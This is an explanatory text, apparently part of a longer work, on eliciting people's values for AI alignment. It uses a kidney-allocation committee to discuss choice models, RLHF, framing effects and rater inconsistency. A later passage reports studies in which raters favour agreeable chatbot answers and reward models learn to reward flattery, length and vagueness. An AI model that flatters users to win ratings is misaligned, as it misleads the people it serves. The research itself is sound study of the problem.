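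To score it, a researcher averages the items for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all the items. Suppose two committee members both average 4 on tradition. The first averages 4.5 over all the items, so her tradition score is −0.5, making it one of her lower priorities. The second averages 3.2, so his tradition score is +0.8. The adjustment removes the effect of a habit of agreeing with everything and leaves only how a person ranks the values against each other.

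A profile of this kind covers situations nobody asked about, but someone has to work out how it applies to each case. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model label each of the 19 values as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1) to a request for advice. They multiplied each label by the user's score for that value and steered the chatbot's reply towards the two values with the highest results. The replies matched users' profiles better than those from a chatbot given the whole profile or the user's demographic details. For the kidney committee, this method could show that a member who cares about equal treatment will probably care about the queue, but not how many years of waiting should outweigh ten years of life.

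With all these formats, the researcher must already know which considerations to ask about. An open question can find them. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used one in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, a study of exchanges in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider, health-related behaviour such as drinking 53 times, and general health 44 times. Having dependents was fourth with only 18 mentions, so the researchers took just the top three into the next stage.

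Such counts measure which factors came to mind, which may differ from the factors people would accept. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably helped it rank first. Only nine responses favoured considering a criminal record, but Freedman and colleagues point out that many more people might have said yes if asked directly. Just eight mentioned the patient's future, including life expectancy after surgery, which is one of the two things the kidney committee is arguing about.

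### Hypotheticals

A hypothetical question can separate things that normally occur together, such as waiting for a kidney and suffering during the wait. Somebody could ask the committee's members whether waiting should still count if a new drug made dialysis comfortable.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong based a definition of preferences on questions like this. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he argues that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, but can call up many more when prompted by something like a friend's question, an email or an item on television. Armstrong imagines a complete record of the judgements a person would make, aloud or silently, in response to every possible prompt. Each prompt must be short and the first one she meets in some period, such as a week, so that an AI system finds out her values without changing them.

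Nobody could collect a record of how a person would respond to each prompt if it came first, because once she has met one prompt, the next is no longer the first. A system would have to estimate those responses. Armstrong uses the term "one-step hypotheticals" for prompts that raise an issue new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. She is asked what she would think on meeting the problem for the first time, not what she would think if she were wiser or better informed.

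When a reader asked whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or make people invent some, Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict each other more than answers to familiar questions do, but in patterns that a system could learn from. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), he imagines someone putting a price on a small violin. Her answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and rise when the description includes the word "handmade". In practice, he says, a system could ask her only once or twice before her attitude to the violin changed and spoiled the later answers.

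One commenter doubted that the later answers are the spoiled ones, since people usually reach better opinions when they think longer. Which answer to prefer seems to depend on how the hospital will use it. A first reaction is better evidence of what the members thought before anyone questioned them, but a policy they will have to defend to patients should probably rest on the answer they give after thinking.

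### Why answers need a choice model

When a member puts A before B, the hospital can't be sure that she values years of life more than waiting, because she might have chosen differently on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) found that people who judged the same pairs of kidney patients repeatedly over two weeks departed from their usual answer to a controversial pair 10 to 18% of the time. If every answer had to fit one set of values exactly, a single inconsistency would rule out every possible set. A choice model avoids this by assigning a probability to each answer that a person with given values could give.

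The most widely used choice model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score *s*, and the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores:

ln [*P*(A over B) / *P*(B over A)] = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>

which is the same as

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

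Suppose the member's score for a patient includes 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.2 for each year waited. Patient A scores 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6, and B scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4. The difference is 0.2, so she chooses A about 55% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference.

The ratio of the weights gives the exchange rate, two years of life for a year of waiting. Their overall size measures how consistently she chooses. If both weights were ten times larger, the exchange rate would stay the same, but the difference would be 2 and she would choose A 88% of the time.

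The 55% is also ambiguous when several people answer. It could mean that each person wavers, or that just over half of them always choose A. In one pair of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' data, the first would gain 10 years and had waited 5, while the second would gain 20 and had waited 3. The patients also differed in weight, dependents and ability to work. Overall, participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, but on average each participant gave his or her own more common answer 86% of the time. If they had all shared the same 53% tendency, that figure would have been only about 60%. Most of the apparent noise was disagreement between people, and a hospital that fitted one set of weights to all of them would mistake that disagreement for individual indecision.

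### How many answers it takes

If the member never made mistakes, choosing A would show that 10 years of life outweigh 4 years of waiting for her, so a year of waiting counts for at most 2.5 years of life. If she can make mistakes, her answer only makes some weights more likely and others less likely. Suppose the system knows that her weight for a year of life is 0.1, and thinks it equally likely that her weight for a year of waiting is 0.2 or 0.4. She would choose A 55% of the time if the weight is 0.2 and 35% of the time if it is 0.4. When she chooses A, the probability that the weight is 0.2 rises from 50% to 61%.

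Asking her about A and B many times would establish that she chooses A 55% of the time, but it would not recover the weights, because weights of 0.02 for a year of life and zero for a year of waiting would also predict 55%. The hospital needs pairs that differ in other ways, such as patients who have waited equally long but would gain different numbers of years, and patients who would gain the same number of years but have waited for different times.

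Health researchers call a survey built from such choices a discrete-choice experiment. It is the most common way to quantify preferences about health care, according to Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*. de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues (2015), in *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare*, give a formula for the number of respondents. For an 80% chance of detecting a weight *w*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is

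*N* > ((0.84 + 1.64) × √*v* / *w*)²

where *v* is the variance of the estimate from one respondent. If each respondent answers one question, about patients who differ by *d* years on one attribute, the Bradley–Terry model makes *v* equal to 1/(*d*²*P*(1 − *P*)). When the gains differ by 10 years, *P* is 73%, *v* is about 0.051, and the hospital needs 32 answers. When the waits differ by 4 years, *P* is 69%, *v* is about 0.29, and it needs 45.

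So 77 answers would probably show that both considerations matter, but measuring how much each matters takes many more. To reduce the standard error of each weight to a tenth of the weight, the hospital would need about 1,240 answers to these two kinds of question. Each of the ten committee members could give 124 answers in about twenty minutes if they took about ten seconds per pair, as Boerstler and colleagues' participants did for controversial pairs. But the estimated gap between A and B would still be 0.2 with a standard error of 0.13, which is too uncertain to say confidently which patient the members' values favour. Better questions would help, but close cases always need many answers.

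Published studies are often small by this standard, although each respondent usually answers several questions. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues reviewed 69 discrete-choice experiments on health care from 2012. Of these, 22 had fewer than 100 respondents, and 49 did not clearly report how the sample size was chosen. A later review, *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, found samples from 46 to 4,000 people.

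### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward from people's comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. The contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair.

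The researchers then trained a neural network, the reward model, to give each clip a score. Training adjusts the network so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit the contractors' answers. The penalty for each answer is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the network gave to the person's choice. If it gave A 55%, the penalty is 0.60 when the person picks A and 0.80 when she picks B. Meanwhile, the program practises earning high scores from the reward model, and people compare new clips of its behaviour. With about an hour of human feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had an obvious formula.

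"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" modifies the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the original model, errors are very unlikely when one option is much better, but a tired contractor can press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. The change caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, so a single mistake distorts the scores less.

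Developers of chat models use the same method with pairs of written responses. Researchers still apply it to explicitly moral questions. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators choose which of two driving sequences was more ethically appropriate, and their choices train a Bradley–Terry reward model for autonomous vehicles.

RLHF elicits values, but it produces a network that outputs scores, with no weight for "years waited" that the committee could read and dispute. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, says that RLHF at best compresses many dimensions into a single number. He also warns that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral principle in discussions of alignment. A system can estimate future reward accurately even if nobody has found out what the relevant moral principles are.

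### What a bare comparison leaves out

Most obviously, a choice doesn't reveal the reason behind it. A member who weighs both considerations and a member who ignores waiting can choose A equally often, as the weights above showed. More comparisons can distinguish these two members, but only if the pairs vary the right attribute. If one of them is reacting to A's age and the questionnaire never varies age separately, her answers won't reveal that reason.

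A comparison also omits how strongly the operator prefers the winning response. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two chatbots that each answer three questions. The first wins one question by correcting a dangerous medical error, and the second wins the other two by writing slightly better. Counting wins favours the second, although almost anyone would prefer the first. They prove that no training method using only the winner of each comparison can always pick the chatbot people would most want.

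The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose an option. Whitfill and Slocum object that choices with very different stakes can have the same frequency. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the frequency can't be measured.

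Their remedy is a trade-off question about money. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took the labellers roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The test favours the model that had seen amounts, and nobody actually paid. Still, the amounts would not have been so predictable if the labellers had invented them at random. A transplant committee might reasonably refuse to put a price on a patient, but it could express the strength of its preferences in years of life instead.

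Choices between pairs of patients don't show how strongly people prefer one to the other. How much this matters depends on how the hospital uses the scores. In the main survey by Freedman and colleagues, 289 people each judged all 28 pairs of eight invented patients. The favourite patient scored 1 and the runner-up 0.236, but the researchers caution that this does not make saving the first more than four times as important. They used the scores only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants, and when they substituted nearly equal scores in the same order, the simulated results hardly changed. A hospital choosing between one favoured patient and two others would need to know how strongly people favoured the first.

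Finally, a comparison omits the context the person had in mind. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* explains that Armstrong uses "partial preference" to mean a comparison together with the mental model behind it. A member who chose A while imagining that B would get the next kidney within a month has not said what she would do if B might die waiting. The hospital can state such facts in the question, but it can't anticipate everything she will assume.

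### Watching instead of asking

People also reveal preferences by what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour a sensible choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this to many kinds of behaviour by treating each as an answer to an unspoken question. The program must be given the options the person had and what each would have led to. It then assumes that the person chose option *c* with probability proportional to e<sup>*βr*(*c*)</sup>, where *r*(*c*) is the reward from that option and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two options and *β* = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A person who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. Similarly,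 a surgeon who overrides the assistant and gives the kidney to B has answered a comparison between B and the assistant's choice.

The inference fails if the program uses the wrong set of options, for example by including A on a day when a fever had ruled it out. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand.

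Surveys can predict behaviour quite well when researchers design them carefully. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable* (de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues) tested discrete-choice experiments against choices that mimicked real decisions about health care. The most promising combination of survey design and statistical model correctly predicted over 93% of individual choices. The models had to allow for how people differed in their preferences and in how consistently they chose. The study doesn't show how people choose when the consequences are real.

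Suppose the committee's members say that waiting time should count, but their records show no sign that it ever has. They may have told the survey what sounded fair, or pressure and habit may have kept them from acting on what they believe. The records alone can't show which, since many different values fit the same behaviour. The hospital could show the members their past decisions and ask whether they stand by them. If they call those decisions mistakes, the assistant shouldn't learn to repeat them. If they defend them by naming something the survey left out, the hospital needs to add it.

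## How wording, order, time and situation change the answers

A mismatch between the committee's survey and its records can also come from the survey itself. People often answer the same question differently if its wording, its place on the form or the day they answer it changes. A single survey doesn't show this, because each person sees only one version once. Researchers detect it by giving different versions to similar groups, or by asking the same people again.

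### The same facts in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. Only 22% chose the certain option when it was described as 400 deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect, because the description changes the choice while the outcomes stay the same.

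In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size. It is less certain that the effect shows a mistake. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), Mandel points out that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". In two of his three experiments, he tested descriptions that made clear the numbers were exact, and the effect disappeared. A hospital describing survival rates to its committee should therefore write "exactly 80 of 100 patients live and 20 die", which also gives both frames.

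Raters of AI systems respond to wording too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a person's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A careful rater might see some difference between these two requests, but a gap of 100 points is hard to justify.

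### Choosing, pricing and counting

The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair from a later version, one bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other one. Of the 173 people in the first experiment, 127 did this in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The usual explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they set a price, but pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose.

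The economists Grether and Plott set out to show that this finding had no bearing on economics. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), tested whether people had answered carelessly because they had no money at stake. People who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher slightly more than half the time without real money at stake, and about 70% of the time with it.

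Something similar could happen on the transplant committee. A member answers the trade-off question in years of life, which may draw her attention towards years of life and away from waiting. She might put B first when she compares the two files, but then give a figure below 20 for the years that A would have to gain, which implies that A should come first.

People can also neglect amounts. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The groups may have treated all three as small problems, because they were also told what share of the bird population was at risk, which ranged only from "much less than 1%" to about 2%. In a 1997 review, Carson found that most later studies did detect some response to quantity. That is a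 low standard for a hospital. In a large enough sample, a rise from $80 to $88 would also count as a response, though it is only 10% more money for a hundred times as many birds. If a member would give up the same amount of fairness to save 10 patients as to save 1,000, her answer shows that she cares about saving patients but not how much.

### Order and imaginary stakes

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether training in ethics protects people from order effects. The researchers gave moral dilemmas in different orders to 324 professional philosophers, to other academics and to people outside universities. In one dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a bystander in front of it. In another, someone can save the five by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. People who judged the pushing case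 first tended to judge the switching case more harshly. The philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's, and the order also changed how many of them later endorsed the general principles involved.

An order effect may involve some reasoning. A person who has just condemned pushing might notice that switching also kills somebody, and want to treat the two alike. But if the opposite order leads the same sort of person to the opposite conclusion, the answers the hospital collects partly reflect the order of its form. For example, if the first file on the form describes a man who died after 9 years on the list, members will probably give waiting time more weight in the next few cases than if that file had come last.

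Answers to imaginary questions also differ from choices with consequences. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and colleagues, 2005) covered 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they really paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, though in some studies it was far higher. For moral choices, the direction of the difference can be less obvious. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn and colleagues, 2018), participants could press a button to divert what they believed was an electric shock from five mice to one. About 84% did so, while 66% of a group who only imagined the situation said they would. Answers to the usual written dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. Running this test with real kidney allocations would be unethical, so the committee's past decisions are the nearest available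 check on its hypothetical ones.

### Asking the same people again

Boerstler and colleagues, whose kidney study supplied the error rates for the choice model above, kept the wording fixed and changed only the day and the layout. They asked participants to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two working weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, sometimes with the patients swapped from left to right and their details reordered. Many people dropped out, and the researchers analysed those who had answered at least half the questions, 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

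Stability was the share of showings on which a person gave their more common answer. The lowest possible score is therefore 50%, and somebody who flipped a coin over 20 showings would score about 59%. In the second study, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three pairs where nearly everybody agreed, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the three controversial pairs. Given how much people varied around those averages, the same person would answer differently on two showings of a controversial pair about one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

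Haste doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers kept only answers that took at least 9 seconds, average stability over all six pairs was 92.1%, against 93.1% for all answers. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). Misclicks are also an unlikely explanation, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The amount of information wasn't the cause either, since the patients in one of the pairs with 99% stability differed on all five listed characteristics.

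How close the two patients were in the person's own eyes did predict instability. The researchers used each participant's answers to estimate Bradley–Terry scores for the patients. On the controversial pairs, participants changed sides more often when the scores were closer (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). A choice model predicts this pattern, but the pattern creates a practical problem because answers are least dependable on close pairs, which give the most information about where a person draws the line between two considerations.

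The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers, so even an artificial respondent who followed one rule perfectly reached only 89%. Because real people scored lower than that, they seem to have changed how they made decisions from one session to the next, although they still resembled themselves more than they resembled others.

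These studies used small samples of Americans with nothing at stake. Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), and analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who had completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more conflicting considerations.

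Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median by the stability of their answers and, separately, by the stability of the models fitted to their sessions. The 147 people who were more stable on both measures relied increasingly on the consideration they cared about most. The 153 who were less stable on both kept using many considerations and weighted them differently from one session to the next. When a neural network was trained on one person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. In most of that group's sessions, errors also increased as more questions passed between training and testing. A kidney assistant trained in January on a less stable member's answers might no longer match her in March, although the study covered only about two weeks and can't show how far people drift over months.

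### People who rate AI answers

Raters who compare chatbot answers are similarly inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test from 2026 in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were less consistent when they had first called an answer "slightly better", so the researchers used only the "much better" judgements to test their models.

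Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in another dataset, PRISM, where the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 57% of the cases to "non-attitudes", where people have no opinion but give one because they were asked, and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. They defined non-attitudes partly by whether the exchange contained anything to have an opinion about, so these percentages mostly describe which kinds of exchange participants repeated.

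Inconsistent raters can also push a result in one direction. In the harmfulness dataset, raters who were more inconsistent than average gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better-trained model.

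Raters may also favour features that have little to do with quality:

- **Length and layout.** Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. After allowing for which model wrote each answer and for other features of style, they found that a typical difference in length (one standard deviation) went with 8.3% higher odds of winning. For bold text the figure was 11.0%. These would turn an even contest into one of about 52% or 53%. Position on the screen made no measurable difference.
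- **Agreement.** Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people about personal conflicts, one with invented conflicts and one with the participants' own. In both, people rated the answers about 9% higher in quality when the chatbot took the user's side.
- **Confidence.** In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of a set of wrong statements when an AI system made them plainly and 34% when it hedged them. The experiment measured whether people relied on the statements, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings.
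- **Reputation.** Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with a chatbot after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. Before using it, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read the unflattering one at 4.79. Three tasks later the gap had narrowed but not closed, although the description had made no difference to the quality of the work.

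It is hard to tell how much of the preference for longer answers is bias. A longer answer may be more complete, and Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that adjusting rankings for style brought them closer to independent measures of ability. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes a test in which people judged the same pairs again with the lengths reversed, but the method could not separate a preference for length from a judgement of quality.

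Agreement raises the same difficulty, since a user who is right deserves an answer that agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three large datasets of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public voting site) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid. When users made unfounded moral or personal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it. The bias therefore depends on who rates the answers and what task they are given.

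Training can enlarge a small bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On average, people slightly preferred answers without the additions (a correlation of −0.12), but reward models trained on human comparisons clearly favoured answers with them (+0.36). A likely reason is that in a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people had picked that one 65.5% of the time. Some of those answers were probably better for other reasons, but the models learned to reward the lists.

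### Does the question create the preference?

Psychologists and economists draw different conclusions from these errors. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options in their heads. On this view, choosing and pricing are two ways of building a preference, and neither result is the true preference that the other distorts.

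Plott replied in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) with what he called the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. He argues that people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and that researchers who stop there mistake inexperience for the absence of a preference.

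The best support for Plott's view comes from markets. Cox and Grether (1996) repeated the betting experiment as a series of auctions in which people saw the results of each round. After five rounds, their bids generally matched their choices. But *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies—and Creates New Ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports that market experience can remove the usual reversals and produce new ones in the opposite direction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are simply uncovering what they had wanted all along.

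Other evidence favours Slovic. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with above-median numbers offered 57 to 107% more than the others. Yet their bids were consistent in that nearly everyone offered more for the better of two similar wines. Later replications found a much weaker effect, so its size is doubtful. The experiment still shows how consistent answers could rest on an arbitrary starting point, so consistency may not prove that a preference is real.

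Moral questions fit Plott's conditions badly. A trader who bids too much loses money and learns from it, but a committee member who gives the kidney to A never finds out whether B was the right choice, because no later event shows how much a year of waiting should count. Some participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study made 600 judgements without such feedback. Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied philosophers again in 2015 and found that neither expertise on the issues nor a previously stable opinion reduced the effects of order and framing.

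Slovic's view still allows for some preferences that exist before the survey. Participants gave the same answer 99% of the time on the easy kidney pairs after the researchers had shuffled the layout, so the questions can't have created those preferences from nothing. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes a person's preferences between actions from the values that inform them, and considers instability only in the preferences, leaving open how stable the values are. A member could be committed to both equality and saving lives for years and still have no settled view on how to trade them off until she fills in the form. Plausibly, people bring general values and many stable judgements to the survey, but construct the trade-offs between values, which the hospital's assistant most needs to learn, as they answer.

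### When a different answer is not an error

Some changes in an answer are reasonable responses to the situation rather than faults. A member might give waiting more weight in a month when the dialysis unit is overcrowded. She might also answer differently as a committee member than as a patient's friend, because the roles carry different duties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social role instead of with anyone's preferences in general. If values depend on the situation in this way, averaging the member's answers across months and roles would produce a weight she never held.

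Keswani and colleagues conclude that data on choices alone can't show why some people came to rely on fewer considerations over time, because the sequence of choices looks the same whether they worked out what they thought or grew tired. In the first case, the assistant should follow their later answers, while in the second, the earlier answers are better.

Variation in a person's answers can also show that they have no strong view. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that someone who alternates between two nearly equal patients may be indifferent between them while following a stable policy. The choice still matters to the patients, so the hospital needs a fair way to make it, such as a lottery or choosing whoever was referred first.

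Calling answers "situated" could become an excuse for any inconsistency. One test is to show the member both answers, describe how the circumstances differed, and ask whether she would defend the difference to a patient. She could say that the unit was full in March, and others could dispute that, but nobody would defend a ranking by saying that A's file was on the left. For this test to work, the hospital has to record the circumstances of each answer, including the date, the order of the files and the role in which the member answered.

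### What reduces the errors

The simplest remedy is to vary the features of the form that should not affect the answers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a form's wording raises every score by 5 points, and that sixteen members' answers have a standard deviation of 8 points. The typical error of the average is √(5² + 8²/16), or about 5.4 points. If half the members receive a reversed wording that lowers scores by 5, the two biases cancel and the error falls to 2. The 10-point gap between the halves also shows how much the wording matters. Randomizing the order of the files works the same way, because the first file still influences each member but is no longer the same file for all of them.

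This assumes that the two versions shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, which the hospital can't check. If the two groups in the outbreak experiment had been equal in size, 47% overall would have chosen the certain option. That figure is only the midpoint between the results for the two frames, not a measure of what people "really" think.

Repetition reduces random error. If a member gives her usual answer 86% of the time and the occasions are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. But if she chooses A only 55% of the time, as with A and B in the earlier example, the majority will match her usual answer only 57% of the time. Repetition helps least with the closest cases, where it is mainly useful for showing the hospital that they are close. Boerstler and colleagues advise repeating questions whenever the stakes are high and the questions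 are likely to be difficult. Repeating six of a form's sixty pairs would make it only 10% longer.

The hospital shouldn't assume that an answer is more stable because it comes with a reason. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, found that people who had to justify their choices were no less open to framing. In the 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, which reduced neither framing nor order effects. People can also give reasons for views they don't hold. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed the meaning of two statements on a completed moral survey, then asked people to explain their answers. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for it. Reasons are still useful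 for finding considerations that the form left out, and they are the only way to test whether a member would defend a change.

Members also need a way to say that they are undecided. Ghafouri and colleagues note that answers shift dramatically when surveys add a "don't know" option, which suggests that many people otherwise guess. Yet Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in household surveys and found that leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. People who put in little effort were especially likely to choose it. The hospital still has reason to keep "equal" and "can't compare" as separate answers, because "equal" is a judgement about the patients, while "can't compare" marks a pair worth discussing at the next meeting. If the form also offers "I would rather not answer", a member who often chooses it may object to ranking patients at all.

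## Choosing which question to ask next

A hundred patients form 4,950 pairs, and no committee member has time to judge them all. Most of the answers would add little, because the hospital could predict them from the others. An adaptive questionnaire saves effort by choosing each question based on the answers so far.

The system starts with several hypotheses about what the member values and gives each one a probability. A choice model such as Bradley–Terry gives the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. The system scores the questions it could ask, asks the one with the highest score, and uses the member's answer to update the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule. It then rescores the remaining questions and repeats the process until another answer would not be worth the member's time. The designer has to decide how to score a question.

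### Scoring a question by its information

Suppose the system has only two hypotheses about a member, that she puts life-years first or that she puts waiting time first, and considers them equally likely. It can ask her one of two questions, each a choice between two patients, A and B. In Question 1, A would gain more life-years but B has waited longer. In Question 2, A would gain more life-years and has also waited slightly longer, so she will probably choose A whichever she puts first.

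| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "A" if she puts life-years first | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of "A" if she puts waiting first | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of "A" overall | 55% | 85% |
| Expected information gain | 0.40 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Probability of life-years first, after "A" | 82% | 53% |
| Probability of life-years first, after "B" | 11% | 33% |

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the system's uncertainty. The unit of uncertainty is the bit, and the formula for it is entropy, *H* = −Σ*p* log₂ *p*, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The gain from a question is

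*H*(answer) − Σ *P*(*h*) *H*(answer | *h*)

where *h* runs over the hypotheses. For Question 1, the overall chance of "A" is 55%, which has an entropy of 0.993 bits. If the system already knew her values, the entropy of her answer would be 0.469 or 0.722 bits, with an average of 0.595. The difference is 0.40 bits. For Question 2 the average is the same, but the first term is only 0.610, which leaves 0.014.

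An answer may be hard to predict because the system is uncertain about her values or because she wavers. The first term covers both, and subtracting the second removes her wavering. If she would choose between two options at random whatever her values were, nobody could predict her answer, and it would yield no information about her values.

After she answers "A" to Question 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she puts life-years first as 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 82%. A second question of the same kind would now provide 0.26 bits of information on average, and another "A" would raise the probability to 95%.

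### Scoring it by the decision at hand

Information gain counts all uncertainty equally, whether or not it affects the decision. Suppose the system also doesn't know whether the member favours parents of young children, and could ask a question that she would answer "yes" 95% of the time if she favours them and 5% of the time if she doesn't. If the system considers both equally likely beforehand, the question has an expected information gain of 0.71 bits, far more than Question 1. But if neither patient has children, her answer can't affect who gets this kidney.

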